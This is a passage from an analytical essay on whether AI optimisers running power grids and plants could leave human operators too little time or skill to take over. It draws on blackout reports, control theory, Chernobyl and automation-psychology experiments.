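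El Manyari and colleagues trained the agents on 50 days, then tested them on 31 other days from the same period and 181 days from a later one. They counted a day as solved if at least one plan kept the grid within the N-1 rule throughout. The agents solved all 31 days from the same period and more than 75 per cent of the later ones, and did better than a set of fixed configurations from experts. On the later days that the agents did not solve, operators would have needed another solution. Producing a plan took four to seven minutes. The simulation used a simplified model of power flow.

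Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024), in *HUGO*, built a way back into the agent itself. Their simulated grid has 118 substations, 186 lines and the mix of power stations expected in 2050. Instead of judging one switching action at a time, the agent aims for whole configurations that they call target topologies. To find these, they ran a rule-based agent through many scenarios and counted how often it could leave each configuration alone. They kept the 500 most frequent. What the new agent does depends on the load of the busiest line:

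- Above 95 per cent, a trained neural network suggests changes to single substations.
- Between 85 and 95 per cent, the agent simulates the 500 targets and looks for one that brings the load below 85 per cent.
- Between 80 and 85 per cent, it leaves the configuration alone.
- Below 80 per cent, it returns altered substations to the default if that doesn't make the grid less stable.

Lehna and colleagues ran each of 52 week-long scenarios with 20 random seeds. With their new agent, the median run lasted a little over four days before the grid failed, compared with about three and a half days for their earlier agent, which had no target topologies, and 19 hours when nothing was done. The agent's most used targets mostly differed from the default at only one or two substations, although the second most used differed at four. Lehna and colleagues think this closeness to the default explains why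 the targets are robust. Part of the advantage may come from the simulator, which sometimes can't compute the power flow when the grid is far from its original configuration, and counts that as a failure.

The experiment gives little idea of how much reversion helps, because the earlier agent could also revert. Reversion is also limited as preparation for a takeover, because it happens when the grid is quiet. If the AI fails on a busy afternoon, the busiest line is probably above 80 per cent and the operators inherit whatever changes the agent has made so far. They can't always undo them at once, because the grid may have been overloaded in its default configuration.

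These three studies weaken premise 2 as a general claim. An optimiser can search a huge space and still do well with configurations that differ from the default at only a few substations. But all three are simulations, and their designers had their own reasons to stay close to the default, such as robustness and less switching. An owner whose savings came from configurations further from the default would have a reason to relax the limit.

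### What operators understand of optimisers

Research on how well operators follow an optimiser comes largely from plants that use model predictive control (MPC). In *The MPC elucidator* (2002), Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues analysed the work of MPC operators and found that their displays, with tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not properly support monitoring, diagnosis or control. They designed a better display and argued that good design can make such a controller simpler to operate and easier to understand. At least some of the operators' confusion therefore came from the displays rather than the optimiser's choices.

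Almost twenty years later, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues were still developing visual tools to help engineers and operators diagnose odd behaviour in MPC (*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, 2021). In a thesis on the subject, Elnawawi writes that common software packages show their models in dense tables, and that few people are expert in them.

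Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) write in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* that a correct move by an MPC controller can look wrong to an operator. The moves are hardest to follow in plants that recycle a lot of heat and material, where a change in one place has effects in many others. They found few studies that measured this difficulty, so they built a simulated plant, with two reactors and a separator, that records its operators' every keystroke and mouse movement.

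Forbes and colleagues described operators who switch MPC off when they don't understand it. Doing so also keeps the plant out of unfamiliar states. The company loses money, but its staff keep practising on a plant they know. This safeguard depends on operators being willing and able to overrule the software, and they may be less willing once an AI has been right for a year. By then they may be monitoring a computer whose decisions they cannot follow, as Bainbridge described in 1983.

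Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argue in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* that operators need to be able to both understand an optimiser and predict it. An operator might be able to predict that the AI will idle two chillers whenever power is expensive without understanding how it reaches that decision, and this may be enough to prepare for a takeover. Hebert (2012) warns in *Under the Hood with MPC* that model predictive control (MPC) isn't designed for abnormal situations, so even operators who know the optimiser well still need to know the plant's process.

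Grid operators rely heavily on experience. Marot, Rozier and colleagues, who work for RTE, the operator of the French transmission grid, report in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that operators use it to look for solutions mostly by hand, then check them in a simulator. An operator can need months to learn a different system. Marot and colleagues want an AI assistant to help operators use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility as they do now, more often and in more varied ways. Operators would then face more unfamiliar configurations, though they would still approve them. The paper sets out a vision for the assistant and does not test one.

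Koster watched eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. They used GridOptions, an AI-based tool in early development that recommends grid configurations, and compared its suggestions with their own judgement. GridOptions takes its data from forecasting software, which processes raw measurements. Koster found that each layer saves work but makes it harder to check the details underneath. The forecasts gave no reasons for the problems they predicted, so the operators had to piece together an explanation from several systems.

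Koster also noticed that operators could glance at the large map of the grid, which looked like a tangle to an outsider, and recognise where problems were clustering and how flows were shifting. This skill would probably suffer if an AI kept rearranging the substations, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Hidden settings in South Australia's 2016 blackout

Operators were surprised by settings they didn't know about long before AI ran any part of a grid. On September 28th 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia and the voltage dipped six times in about 90 seconds. Wind turbines can normally keep running through such dips, but many had a protection setting that limited how many dips they would tolerate in two minutes. Five wind farms had a limit of two, and most of their turbines disconnected or cut their output at the third dip. Three others had a limit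 of five and stopped at the sixth. The Waterloo farm had a limit of ten and kept running through all six.

South Australia lost 456 megawatts of wind power in less than seven seconds. The power line from Victoria took up the difference, overloaded and tripped, and about 850,000 customers lost power. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by the market operator, AEMO, acknowledges that AEMO "was unaware of this protection feature", which the wind farms' simulation models did not include. According to InDaily's *Wind farms blindsided by "sleeping dog" shutdown system* (2016), the setting also surprised the wind farms' operators.

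The limit had a sound purpose, since repeated dips strain the turbines and heat some of their components. Knowing the setting a day earlier could have helped the control room, though knowing the reason for it would not have helped anyone there during those seven seconds. From October 3rd, AEMO capped the output of the affected farms in case several failed together, and it lifted the cap once their owners had raised the limits. The following March, three severe faults struck within two seconds, and the farms that had disconnected first in September stayed connected.

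This history supports the objection that hidden settings were a problem before AI. It also shows that engineers can solve the problem by finding the setting, adding it to the models and changing it. That worked because the limits stayed the same until someone changed them. An optimiser may choose new setpoints every few minutes, so operators would need a record updated as often as the setpoints change, not a single disclosure. The blackout also doesn't show people failing to take over from an optimiser, because the settings belonged to protection systems and no optimiser had stopped.

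### Whether operators need to know why

A further objection to premise 2 is that operators need to know where to steer the plant, and can often steer it there without knowing how it reached its current state. Koster saw this happen when the load on part of the grid rose to 110 per cent and then 120 per cent of its limit, although the forecast had shown no problem. The senior operator simulated two ways of rerouting the power. Neither worked, and paying power stations to produce less would have taken too long, so he isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload but left that area without N-1 security. He then arranged for two producers to cut their output.

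He found the cause only after that. A plant that had declared it would produce nothing was generating 70 megawatts. He had stabilised the grid without knowing this, by moving it to a state that was riskier than normal but that he understood.

He did know the position of the switches, and he had a simulator to test each move, but he had no explanation for one unexpected flow. An operator who takes over from an AI may also be unsure of the configuration. In the original data-centre example, the crew didn't know which valves were closed or why two chillers were off. A good display can show within seconds which valves are closed.

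The reason the chillers are idle matters if it limits what the operators can do next. If the AI turned them off because electricity was expensive, the operators can ignore the reason and start them, but if it did so because a bearing was overheating, starting them could wreck the machines. If the AI system reports only its setpoints, the operators would have to find out for themselves which reason applies. To take over, they mainly need to know the present configuration, a safe route to a base state and which equipment they must not use. They can usually wait for a full account of why the optimiser ran two chillers instead of four.

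## How much time the plant leaves an operator

How long operators can wait for an explanation depends on how fast the plant approaches a limit. In the cooling plant, the hall warmed at a steady rate, so raising its starting temperature from 22 °C to 28 °C cut the time available from 20 minutes to 8. Other equipment warms quickly at first and then levels off, and some becomes unsafe within a second of losing its controller.

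### A model from air traffic control

In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration asked a panel of experts how far to automate the work of air traffic controllers. The panel's report, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998), includes a model of how controllers would recover if the automation failed.

In the model, automation lets more aircraft use the same airspace. If they fly closer together, a controller has less time to keep them apart when a system fails, and fewer safe manoeuvres to choose from. At some point, none is left. Automation probably also makes the traffic more complex, because it replaces standard routes with ones that suit each aircraft and vary from day to day. Controllers then find it harder to keep track of the traffic, and their manual skills fade with disuse. The panel assumed that a less skilled controller who is less aware of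 the situation will respond more slowly.

Safety depends on the gap between the time an operator has and the time the operator needs. The panel plotted both on one graph. As the level of automation rises, the time available falls and the time needed grows.

The graph is not based on measurements. The panel called its curve for the time needed "plausible, but hypothetical", and asked for studies of how people respond to rare emergencies. It also allowed for some effects in the other direction. Automation that stops aircraft from bunching up can increase capacity without packing them more tightly, so the panel's model shows density either increasing or staying the same. The report's summary omits this qualification and says that automation will increase density. Better displays can help controllers understand the traffic, and a lighter workload can leave them more attention for it. Controllers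 who rely on software to predict conflicts may get worse at predicting them but better at resolving them, because the software alerts them earlier.

The same reservations apply to a plant. An optimiser that pushes a temperature towards its limit leaves the operator less time, but one that spreads power across lightly loaded lines may leave more. The time available also depends on conditions at the moment of failure. The panel pointed out that losing radar is far worse at rush hour than at three in the morning, and a plant's average margin is likewise a poor guide to its margin on a hot afternoon.

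The panel also warned that median response times can support very different conclusions than the slowest ones do. Suppose a plant leaves its operators 8 minutes, half of all crews recover within 6, and one crew in ten needs 12 or more. The plant passes a test based on the median crew, but at least one takeover in ten fails.

### How long an overloaded power line takes to heat up

Physics gives firmer numbers for the time available. Current heats a power line, and a hot line stretches and sags towards the ground, so the grid company sets a maximum temperature. In this example, the limit is 60 °C above the surrounding air, which is where the line settles when it carries its rated current continuously. The steady temperature rise is proportional to the square of the current, so at a fraction *u* of the rated current it is 60*u*² °C.

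The line takes time to get there. With a time constant of 15 minutes, it covers about 63 per cent of the remaining temperature difference every 15 minutes. If a fault elsewhere suddenly lifts the current from *u* to *k* times the rating, the temperature rise after *t* minutes is

*θ*(*t*) = 60[*k*² − (*k*² − *u*²)e^(−*t*/15)]

Setting this equal to 60 gives the time until the line reaches its limit:

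*t* = 15 ln[(*k*² − *u*²)/(*k*² − 1)]

Suppose the fault raises the current to 1.25 times the rating. If the line was carrying 60 per cent of its rated current, the operators have 15 ln(1.2025/0.5625), or about 11.4 minutes. If it was carrying 95 per cent, they have 15 ln(0.66/0.5625), or about 2.4 minutes. The table gives the time available for other loads.

| Load before the fault | Fault lifts it to 110% | To 125% | To 150% |
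|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.0 minutes | 11.4 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| 80% | 15.0 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| 95% | 5.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

These figures understate the benefit of a lightly loaded line, because they assume that the current after the fault is the same however heavily the line was loaded before. The fault has to add 65 percentage points to bring the line at 60 per cent up to 125, but only 30 to bring up the line at 95. If it adds 30 points to both, the lightly loaded line ends up at 90 per cent and never reaches its limit, so the operator has no deadline for that line.

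The calculation leaves out several factors. The metal's resistance rises as it heats up, which shortens the time, while a breeze can lengthen it considerably. The current may keep changing after the fault, and a protection system may disconnect the line before it gets too hot. A line one degree over its limit also sags only slightly more than one just below it.

Because lines heat slowly, grid companies commonly give them emergency ratings, which are higher currents that a line may carry for a limited time, such as 15 minutes or four hours. In this example, a line that starts at 60 per cent of its rated current can carry 117 per cent for 15 minutes, but one that starts at 95 per cent can carry only 103 per cent. An emergency rating therefore depends on the load the engineers assumed before the fault. If they assumed 60 per cent and an optimiser later runs the line at 95, operators who rely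 on the 117 per cent rating have about three and a half minutes instead of 15. Real emergency ratings often allow a higher temperature than normal ones, so operators would regain some of the lost time.

The N-1 rule should also keep most lines out of this position. An optimiser that obeys the rule can load a line to 95 per cent only if no single failure would overload it, or if the operators have a remedy they can apply in time. The 2.4 minutes therefore matter most after two failures close together, or where the owner was relying on the AI to apply a quick remedy.

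### States that are unstable without their controller

After the fault, the line's temperature settles at a new level, which may be too high. Some systems don't settle, such as a broomstick balanced upright on one hand, where a small tilt makes the stick fall faster and so tilt further.

The American control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) wrote about such systems in "Respect the Unstable", a lecture he first gave in 1989. He wanted engineers to remember three facts:

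- Unstable systems are harder to control than stable ones, by an amount that engineers can calculate.
- Their controllers are critical to operation, so the system is safe only while the controller works.
- Even with a controller, they are stable only locally, and a large enough disturbance will carry them out of control.

Engineers measure a system's instability by its unstable pole, *p*. Without correction, a small deviation grows over time *t* in proportion to e^(*pt*), so it doubles every 0.69/*p* seconds. For a stick of length *L* balanced upright with its weight at the top, *p* is √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A shorter stick has a larger *p*, so it falls faster.

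Stein explained the difficulty with a result by the engineer Hendrik Bode:

∫₀^∞ ln|*S*(j*ω*)| d*ω* = π × (the sum of the unstable poles)

The sensitivity, *S*, compares the effect of a disturbance at frequency *ω* with and without the controller. The controller reduces the disturbance where *S* is below 1 and amplifies it where *S* is above 1. For a stable system, the total on the right is zero, so a controller that suppresses slow disturbances must amplify some faster ones. For an unstable system, the total is positive, so the amplification must outweigh the suppression with any controller.

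A real controller can act reliably only up to some frequency *Ω*. If it spreads the amplification as evenly as possible, the sensitivity is e^(π*p*/*Ω*). Stein put *Ω* at 10 to 15 radians per second for a person, or about two cycles per second. At 12 radians per second, a person balancing a 3-metre stick amplifies disturbances 1.6 times, and one balancing a 30-centimetre stick amplifies them 4.5 times, which is enough for small errors to make the stick fall.

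Stein's example from aviation is the X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings. Its unstable pole was as large as 6 radians per second at some speeds, so a deviation could double in about 0.12 seconds. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick, which Stein did not expect a pilot to keep up for very long. Even computers had trouble, because the fuselage began to bend at about 40 radians per second and their sampling rate imposed a similar limit. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the usual military standards, and the aircraft flew only because it got an exemption.

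The designers made the X-29 unstable on purpose. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which works against the lift from the wings and adds weight. The designers wanted slight instability at supersonic speeds, where it improves performance, but this made the aircraft much more unstable at subsonic speeds. A plant owner could accept a similar trade if an unstable operating point earns more.

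Stein wrote of such aircraft, "If the controller fails, you eject or you die." He estimated that even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. A plant that ran all year on a single controller would therefore have about one to nine such failures a year. The X-29 had three digital control channels and three analogue backups, and it completed 374 test flights without incident. The time a pilot needed was far longer than the time available, as premise 3 requires, but premise 5 did not hold because other controllers could take over.

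### A reactor at an unstable temperature

Chemical reactors can be unstable when the reaction gives off heat. A hotter mixture reacts faster and releases more heat, while the cooling system also removes more heat as the temperature rises. If *G*(*T*) is the heat released at temperature *T*, *R*(*T*) the heat removed and *C* the heat capacity, then

*C* d*T*/d*t* = *G*(*T*) − *R*(*T*)

The temperature stays constant where *G* and *R* are equal. But if *G* rises more steeply than *R* at that point, a small rise or fall in temperature keeps growing. The most profitable temperature can be unstable in this way, because too little of the feed may react at a lower, stable temperature, and unwanted reactions may spoil the product at a higher one.

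An optimiser that only compares temperatures at which *G* equals *R* can't distinguish stable ones from unstable ones. Its designers have to add a test of the slopes, or a rule that rejects temperatures where the reactor would run away.

Suppose the AI balancing such a reactor stops when the temperature is 1 unit above target, and the deviation then doubles every 10 minutes. The deviation will use up a margin of *m* units in 10 log₂(*m*) minutes, so a 5-unit margin lasts about 23 minutes. Doubling the margin to 10 units adds only 10 minutes, whereas it would double the time if the temperature drifted at a steady rate. Precise control helps more, since the 5-unit margin would last 56 minutes if the AI had kept the deviation to 0.1 units.

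The operators may have to act well before the reactor reaches its limit. If extra cooling can lower the temperature by at most 0.2 units a minute, it can overcome the growth only while the deviation is below 2.9 units, a point the reactor passes after about 15 minutes. If operators start the extra cooling at 20 minutes, the reactor is still within its limit, but they can no longer stop the rise. This is an example of Stein's third fact, and it shows that the time available can overstate how long people have to act in an unstable state.

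Whether the AI does the balancing itself matters at least as much. If a fixed-rule temperature controller holds the reactor steady and the AI only chooses its setpoint, the reactor stays balanced when the AI stops. If the owner lets the AI control the cooling valve directly, perhaps because it holds the temperature more tightly, the reactor cannot stay balanced without it.

### Stein's account of Chernobyl

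Stein thought the most compelling example of people ignoring his three facts was the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. The reactor was unstable at low power because more steam in its tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. At its normal output of 3,200 megawatts of heat, other effects outweighed this feedback and the reactor was stable. The operating rules therefore allowed it to run for long periods only above 700 megawatts.

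During preparations for a test, the power dropped far below that level, and the operators brought it back up to only 200 megawatts. To do so, they pulled out most of the control rods, which slow the reaction, leaving six to eight in the core instead of the required minimum of 30. They also disabled several automatic shutdown circuits. An automatic controller then barely held the power steady.

When the test began, the amount of steam in the tubes increased. The controller inserted every available rod at full speed, but this was too little and too slow. Stein estimated the unstable pole at 1.5 to 2 radians per second, so the power was doubling in less than half a second. Power reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated level. No operator could have reacted in that time. Stein argued that shortly before this, an automatic shutdown could still have saved the plant if the operators had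 not been able to switch it off.

Stein described this as his own simplified interpretation of a seminar on the accident. His account leaves out the graphite tips of the control rods, which later investigators blamed for strengthening the reaction as the rods went in. No optimiser chose the 200 megawatts. But the steady power reading just before the test is a warning for any plant whose controller is working hard to keep it balanced. Operators who look only at the temperature or power may not notice how much the plant depends on the controller. They also need to see how hard the controller is working and how much further it can go.

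### When losing the AI is enough to cause harm

A plant can be stable with a comfortable margin, stable but close to a limit, or unstable without control. The table compares what happens in each state if the AI stops.

| State | Example | If only the AI stops | If a disturbance follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable with margin | Line at 60% of its rating | The plant stays where it is | Operators usually have time to respond |
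| Stable near a limit | Line at 95% of its rating | The plant stays where it is | Operators may have only minutes |
| Unstable without control | Reactor that the AI balances directly | The plant starts to leave the state | It leaves sooner or faster |

Only a plant that is unstable without control needs its controller at every moment. A stable plant running near a limit gets into trouble when something else goes wrong before the operators have restored the margin. In the cooling plant, the second problem was the large computing job that started as the optimiser crashed.

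Such a coincidence can be rare. Suppose operators need 30 minutes to bring a plant back to a base state, and a serious disturbance occurs on average once a week. If disturbances are unrelated to the loss of the AI, the chance of one during those 30 minutes is about 0.3 per cent. The chance is much higher if a storm or a power cut disturbs the plant and also disables the AI. It is also higher if the AI was constantly countering disturbances, as it did when it used the battery to protect the solar farm's power line. The next passing cloud can overload such a line even if it is stable in Stein's sense.

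### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On April 28th 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. Investigators did not identify AI as a cause, so the blackout provides a baseline for how little time a stressed grid can already give its operators to respond.

The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Equipment can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When they generated less, they also absorbed less, and the voltage went up.

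Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the investigators' final report, says that power on the grid oscillated twice in the half-hour before the collapse. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage on the main network was still below 420 kilovolts. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Then a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Each disconnection removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

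*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence of events to the second. The peninsula's grid began to lose synchronisation with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19. How much time operators had before then depends on which event one counts from.

| Event | Time left |
|---|---|
| First oscillation, 12:03 | 16 minutes before the second oscillation, 30 before the loss of synchronism |
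| Operators ask a power station to start, 12:26 | 7 minutes |
| Rapid voltage rise begins, 12:32:00 | 79 seconds |
| First large disconnection, 12:32:57 | 22 seconds |

The operators recognised before the final minute that they needed more voltage control. But the power station they called at 12:26 could not connect until 14:00, according to *Spain's Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control* (2025). Connecting it would have taken 94 minutes, and the operators had seven minutes before the blackout.

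Operators also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power when connected to the grid. About 58 per cent of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. ENTSO-E found that operators could not connect the rest in time, because they had to decide on each connection and make it manually. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, cite the investigators' conclusion that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that responds to voltage automatically could have limited the rise by then.

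The margin was also smaller than it looked. When the transformer near Granada tripped, the voltage on the main network there was 417.9 kilovolts, about 17 below the Spanish limit of 435. But protection systems often measure the voltage on the other side of a transformer or inside a plant's own network, where it can be higher, so the control room could see a margin on the main network while a plant was about to disconnect. pv magazine reported that the operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

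The American research institute EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning. Its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points out that the software control rooms typically use to check grid security may run only every 5 or 10 minutes, so operators can switch equipment faster than the software can show them the effect. EPRI did not know which tools the Spanish control room had. Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and responsibility for the blackout is in dispute. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said that some power stations had failed to absorb the reactive power the rules required. It also said that its own reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the automatic control those stations should have provided.

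The timings are less certain than they appear in the table. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the investigators' warning that some recordings were missing and others were not synchronised well enough to establish the exact order of events. Even if the timings are off by a few seconds, the operators would not have had time to act.

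UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports the investigators' finding that the peninsula would still have fallen out of step even with significantly more inertia, which comes from the spinning mass of conventional generators and slows the grid's reactions. Automatic schemes that disconnect customers also worked as designed, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers can push the voltage up further.

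The blackout supports the claim in premise 3 that a grid can deteriorate faster than people can respond. It is weaker evidence that AI would be to blame, because the operators ran out of time with no AI involved. A fair test of an AI optimiser would compare the time it leaves operators with the time they have under current practice. To add margin, the investigators recommended that Spain keep its main network within the normal European limit of 420 kilovolts. They also recommended more automation, with reactors that switch automatically and renewable plants that respond to the voltage.

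Albustami and Taha propose software to spot such a state in advance. It calculates whether the next likely event, such as a plant disconnecting, would raise the voltage at any protection device above its trip setting before the available controls could respond. They tested it on a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The software flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the period they studied. Operators of a real grid would need to know each plant's protection settings, or at least the range they fall within, to use it. In Spain, many of those settings differed from what the rules required.

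## How much time and skill an operator needs to take over

Operators have to choose a remedy well before a plant reaches its limit, because the remedy takes time to work. The latest they can choose is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes, which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues call the "last time to decide" in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. In the cooling plant, the servers shut down 8 minutes after the optimiser crashes. If an idle chiller needs 5 minutes to start and cool the hall, the operators have 3 minutes to choose it. The power station that operators called just before the Iberian blackout needed 94 minutes to connect. To connect it before the blackout, they would have had to call it by 10:59, about an hour before the first oscillation.

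Premise 3 is that people need longer to make such decisions after an AI has been running the plant. The 1998 model of air traffic control includes the same assumption about controllers, which was not based on measurements. Laboratory experiments partly support the assumption, but the most realistic experiment does not.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes plants whose designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators, including taking control when the automation can't handle a situation. It argues that automation itself makes people worse at taking control, for several reasons whose effects add up.

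Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new temperature with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the temperature swing around its target. An experienced operator who has only watched the automation for years may perform like a beginner. The operator then can't easily tell whether a fault or a clumsy correction caused the swings.

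Operators also gradually forget how the process behaves. People recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant reacts by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't replace that. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing before taking over. Operators remember what they expect the process to do next and what they have decided to do about it, rather than the raw readings, and this picture takes time to build up. Bainbridge wrote that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once must act on very little information.

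Those 15 to 30 minutes are only a rough guide to the time needed. Bainbridge didn't say how many plants or operators the figure came from, and operators who arrive early, while a colleague is still in control, have no reason to hurry. In an emergency they could probably do something useful sooner, such as turning up all the cooling. But even 15 minutes is almost twice as long as the cooling plant's operators have.

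Takeovers also tend to come at bad moments. If the automation stops because something is wrong with the plant, the usual actions may not work, and the operator needs more skill than normal just when the workload is highest. But an AI optimiser can also stop while the plant is running normally, for example because a server crashed.

Bainbridge thought it unrealistic to expect operators to avoid a sudden takeover by watching closely and stepping in early. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect these events, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Nor can people check every decision of a computer that is faster than they are and takes more factors into account. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", since people can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable,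 and they have a poor basis even for that if the owner installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough.

She was right that it is hard to check whether a decision is the best one, but checking whether it is safe can be much easier. An operator who could never find the cheapest combination of chillers can still see that the hall is too warm. Grid operators can simulate the loss of a line to see whether a configuration would survive it, even if they would not have thought of the configuration themselves.

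More than three decades later, Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation* that the problems remained unresolved. Strauch pointed to accidents to which operators' interactions with automation had contributed. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, accept Bainbridge's ironies but object to engineers' habit of treating people as unreliable components. They argue that systems work only because people adapt to situations the designers didn't foresee. The TenneT operator who isolated part of the grid before he knew what was wrong is an example.

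Such improvisation makes the time needed harder to predict, since a crew may find a shortcut that nobody planned for. Improvising also depends on knowing what the automation can do. Hollnagel and Dekker write that the pilots in the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes had little chance, because nobody had told them about the software that pushed the nose down.

### How automation can hide a growing fault

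Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller holds a reactor at a steady temperature by adjusting a cooling valve, which is normally 60 per cent open. Deposits then start to clog the cooling system, which loses 1 per cent of its original capacity every minute. If cooling is proportional to the valve opening, the opening needed after *t* minutes is 60/(1 − 0.01*t*) per cent.

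| Minutes after clogging starts | Cooling capacity left | Valve opening | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | On target |
| 20 | 80% | 75% | On target |
| 30 | 70% | 86% | On target |
| 40 | 60% | 100% | On target, about to rise |
| 45 | 55% | 100% | Rising |

An operator who watches only the temperature sees nothing wrong for 40 minutes, and then the reactor starts heating up with no spare cooling capacity. An alarm that sounds when the valve is 75 per cent open would give 20 minutes' warning.

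If an optimiser saved money by running the reactor with the valve 90 per cent open, the controller could compensate for the clogging for only 10 minutes before the valve was fully open. The old alarm would sound constantly, so the staff would have to raise its threshold, and it could then give them at most 10 minutes' warning. Bainbridge recommended that automation monitor unusual movements of this kind and fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

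An autopilot hid a problem in this way before Comair Flight 3272 crashed. On January 9th 1997 the turboprop was approaching Detroit on autopilot when a thin, rough layer of ice formed on its wings, adding drag and reducing lift. As the plane slowed towards the 150 knots that air traffic control had assigned, it began to bank too steeply in a left turn, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to resist. The pilots weren't holding the wheel, so they didn't feel this. By the time the autopilot disconnected, the plane was steeply banked and close to a stall. It rolled past vertical within seconds and crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board.

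In its 1998 accident report, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have noticed the unusual force on the wheel, and could have sped up or otherwise avoided losing control. It mainly blamed the Federal Aviation Administration's inadequate standards for flight in icy conditions, and listed the crew's decision to fly in ice near the bottom of the aircraft's speed range as a contributing factor.

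The plane had a thin margin, a hidden fault and an abrupt handover, which is close to what the argument predicts for infrastructure. However, the autopilot was conventional automation, and people had chosen the speed. After the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had so little time that better manual skills might not have saved them. The position of the control wheel could have given them the earlier warning they needed, just as the valve opening could in the reactor.

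### Experiments on the return to manual control

Psychologists call people who monitor a process without controlling it "out of the loop". In an early experiment that Strauch cites, people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one. Later researchers varied how much of the task they automated.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite several studies in which a medium amount of automation was best for people's awareness and skills. In one, from 1995, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people lost less awareness when they kept more control. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999)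 describes a similar test with 30 people. Letting the computer carry out the actions helped while it worked, but made recovery worse after it failed.

Manzey and colleagues asked 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. None of them had used the simulator before. The system kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve. The student then had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which someone or something had to control the affected part of the system.

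One group did all this by hand. In a second group, software diagnosed the fault, and in a third it also listed the actions to take. In the fourth, it carried out the whole plan once the student had confirmed it. All three kinds of software improved performance and reduced workload. When the students had to work by hand again, the fourth group had problems. This fits Bainbridge's point about practice, because the students in the other groups had kept carrying out the actions themselves.

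The students with software also tended to trust it too much, whichever kind they had. In two earlier experiments with this type of simulator, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. An operator who takes over from a failing AI may likewise keep acting on its last, mistaken account of the plant.

A 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, had the opposite result for the return to manual control. Participants whose software acted by itself unless they vetoed it coped better after a complete failure than participants who had to carry out the software's recommendations. The veto group had apparently spent more time checking the software's diagnoses. But it also had a time limit on its vetoes, while the other group had no time limit, and everyone improved a lot with practice, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

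*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance after it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how consistently performance rose or fell with the ranking. A score of 1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it worsened with every increase. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to return to manual control, which only about half of the experiments measured. Awareness of the situation also fell as automation increased, with an average score of −0.29.

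The harm was most likely once the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. An AI that chooses setpoints does this, and so does one that only recommends them, such as Evonik's. Having a person approve each change may therefore protect operators' skills less than it seems to.

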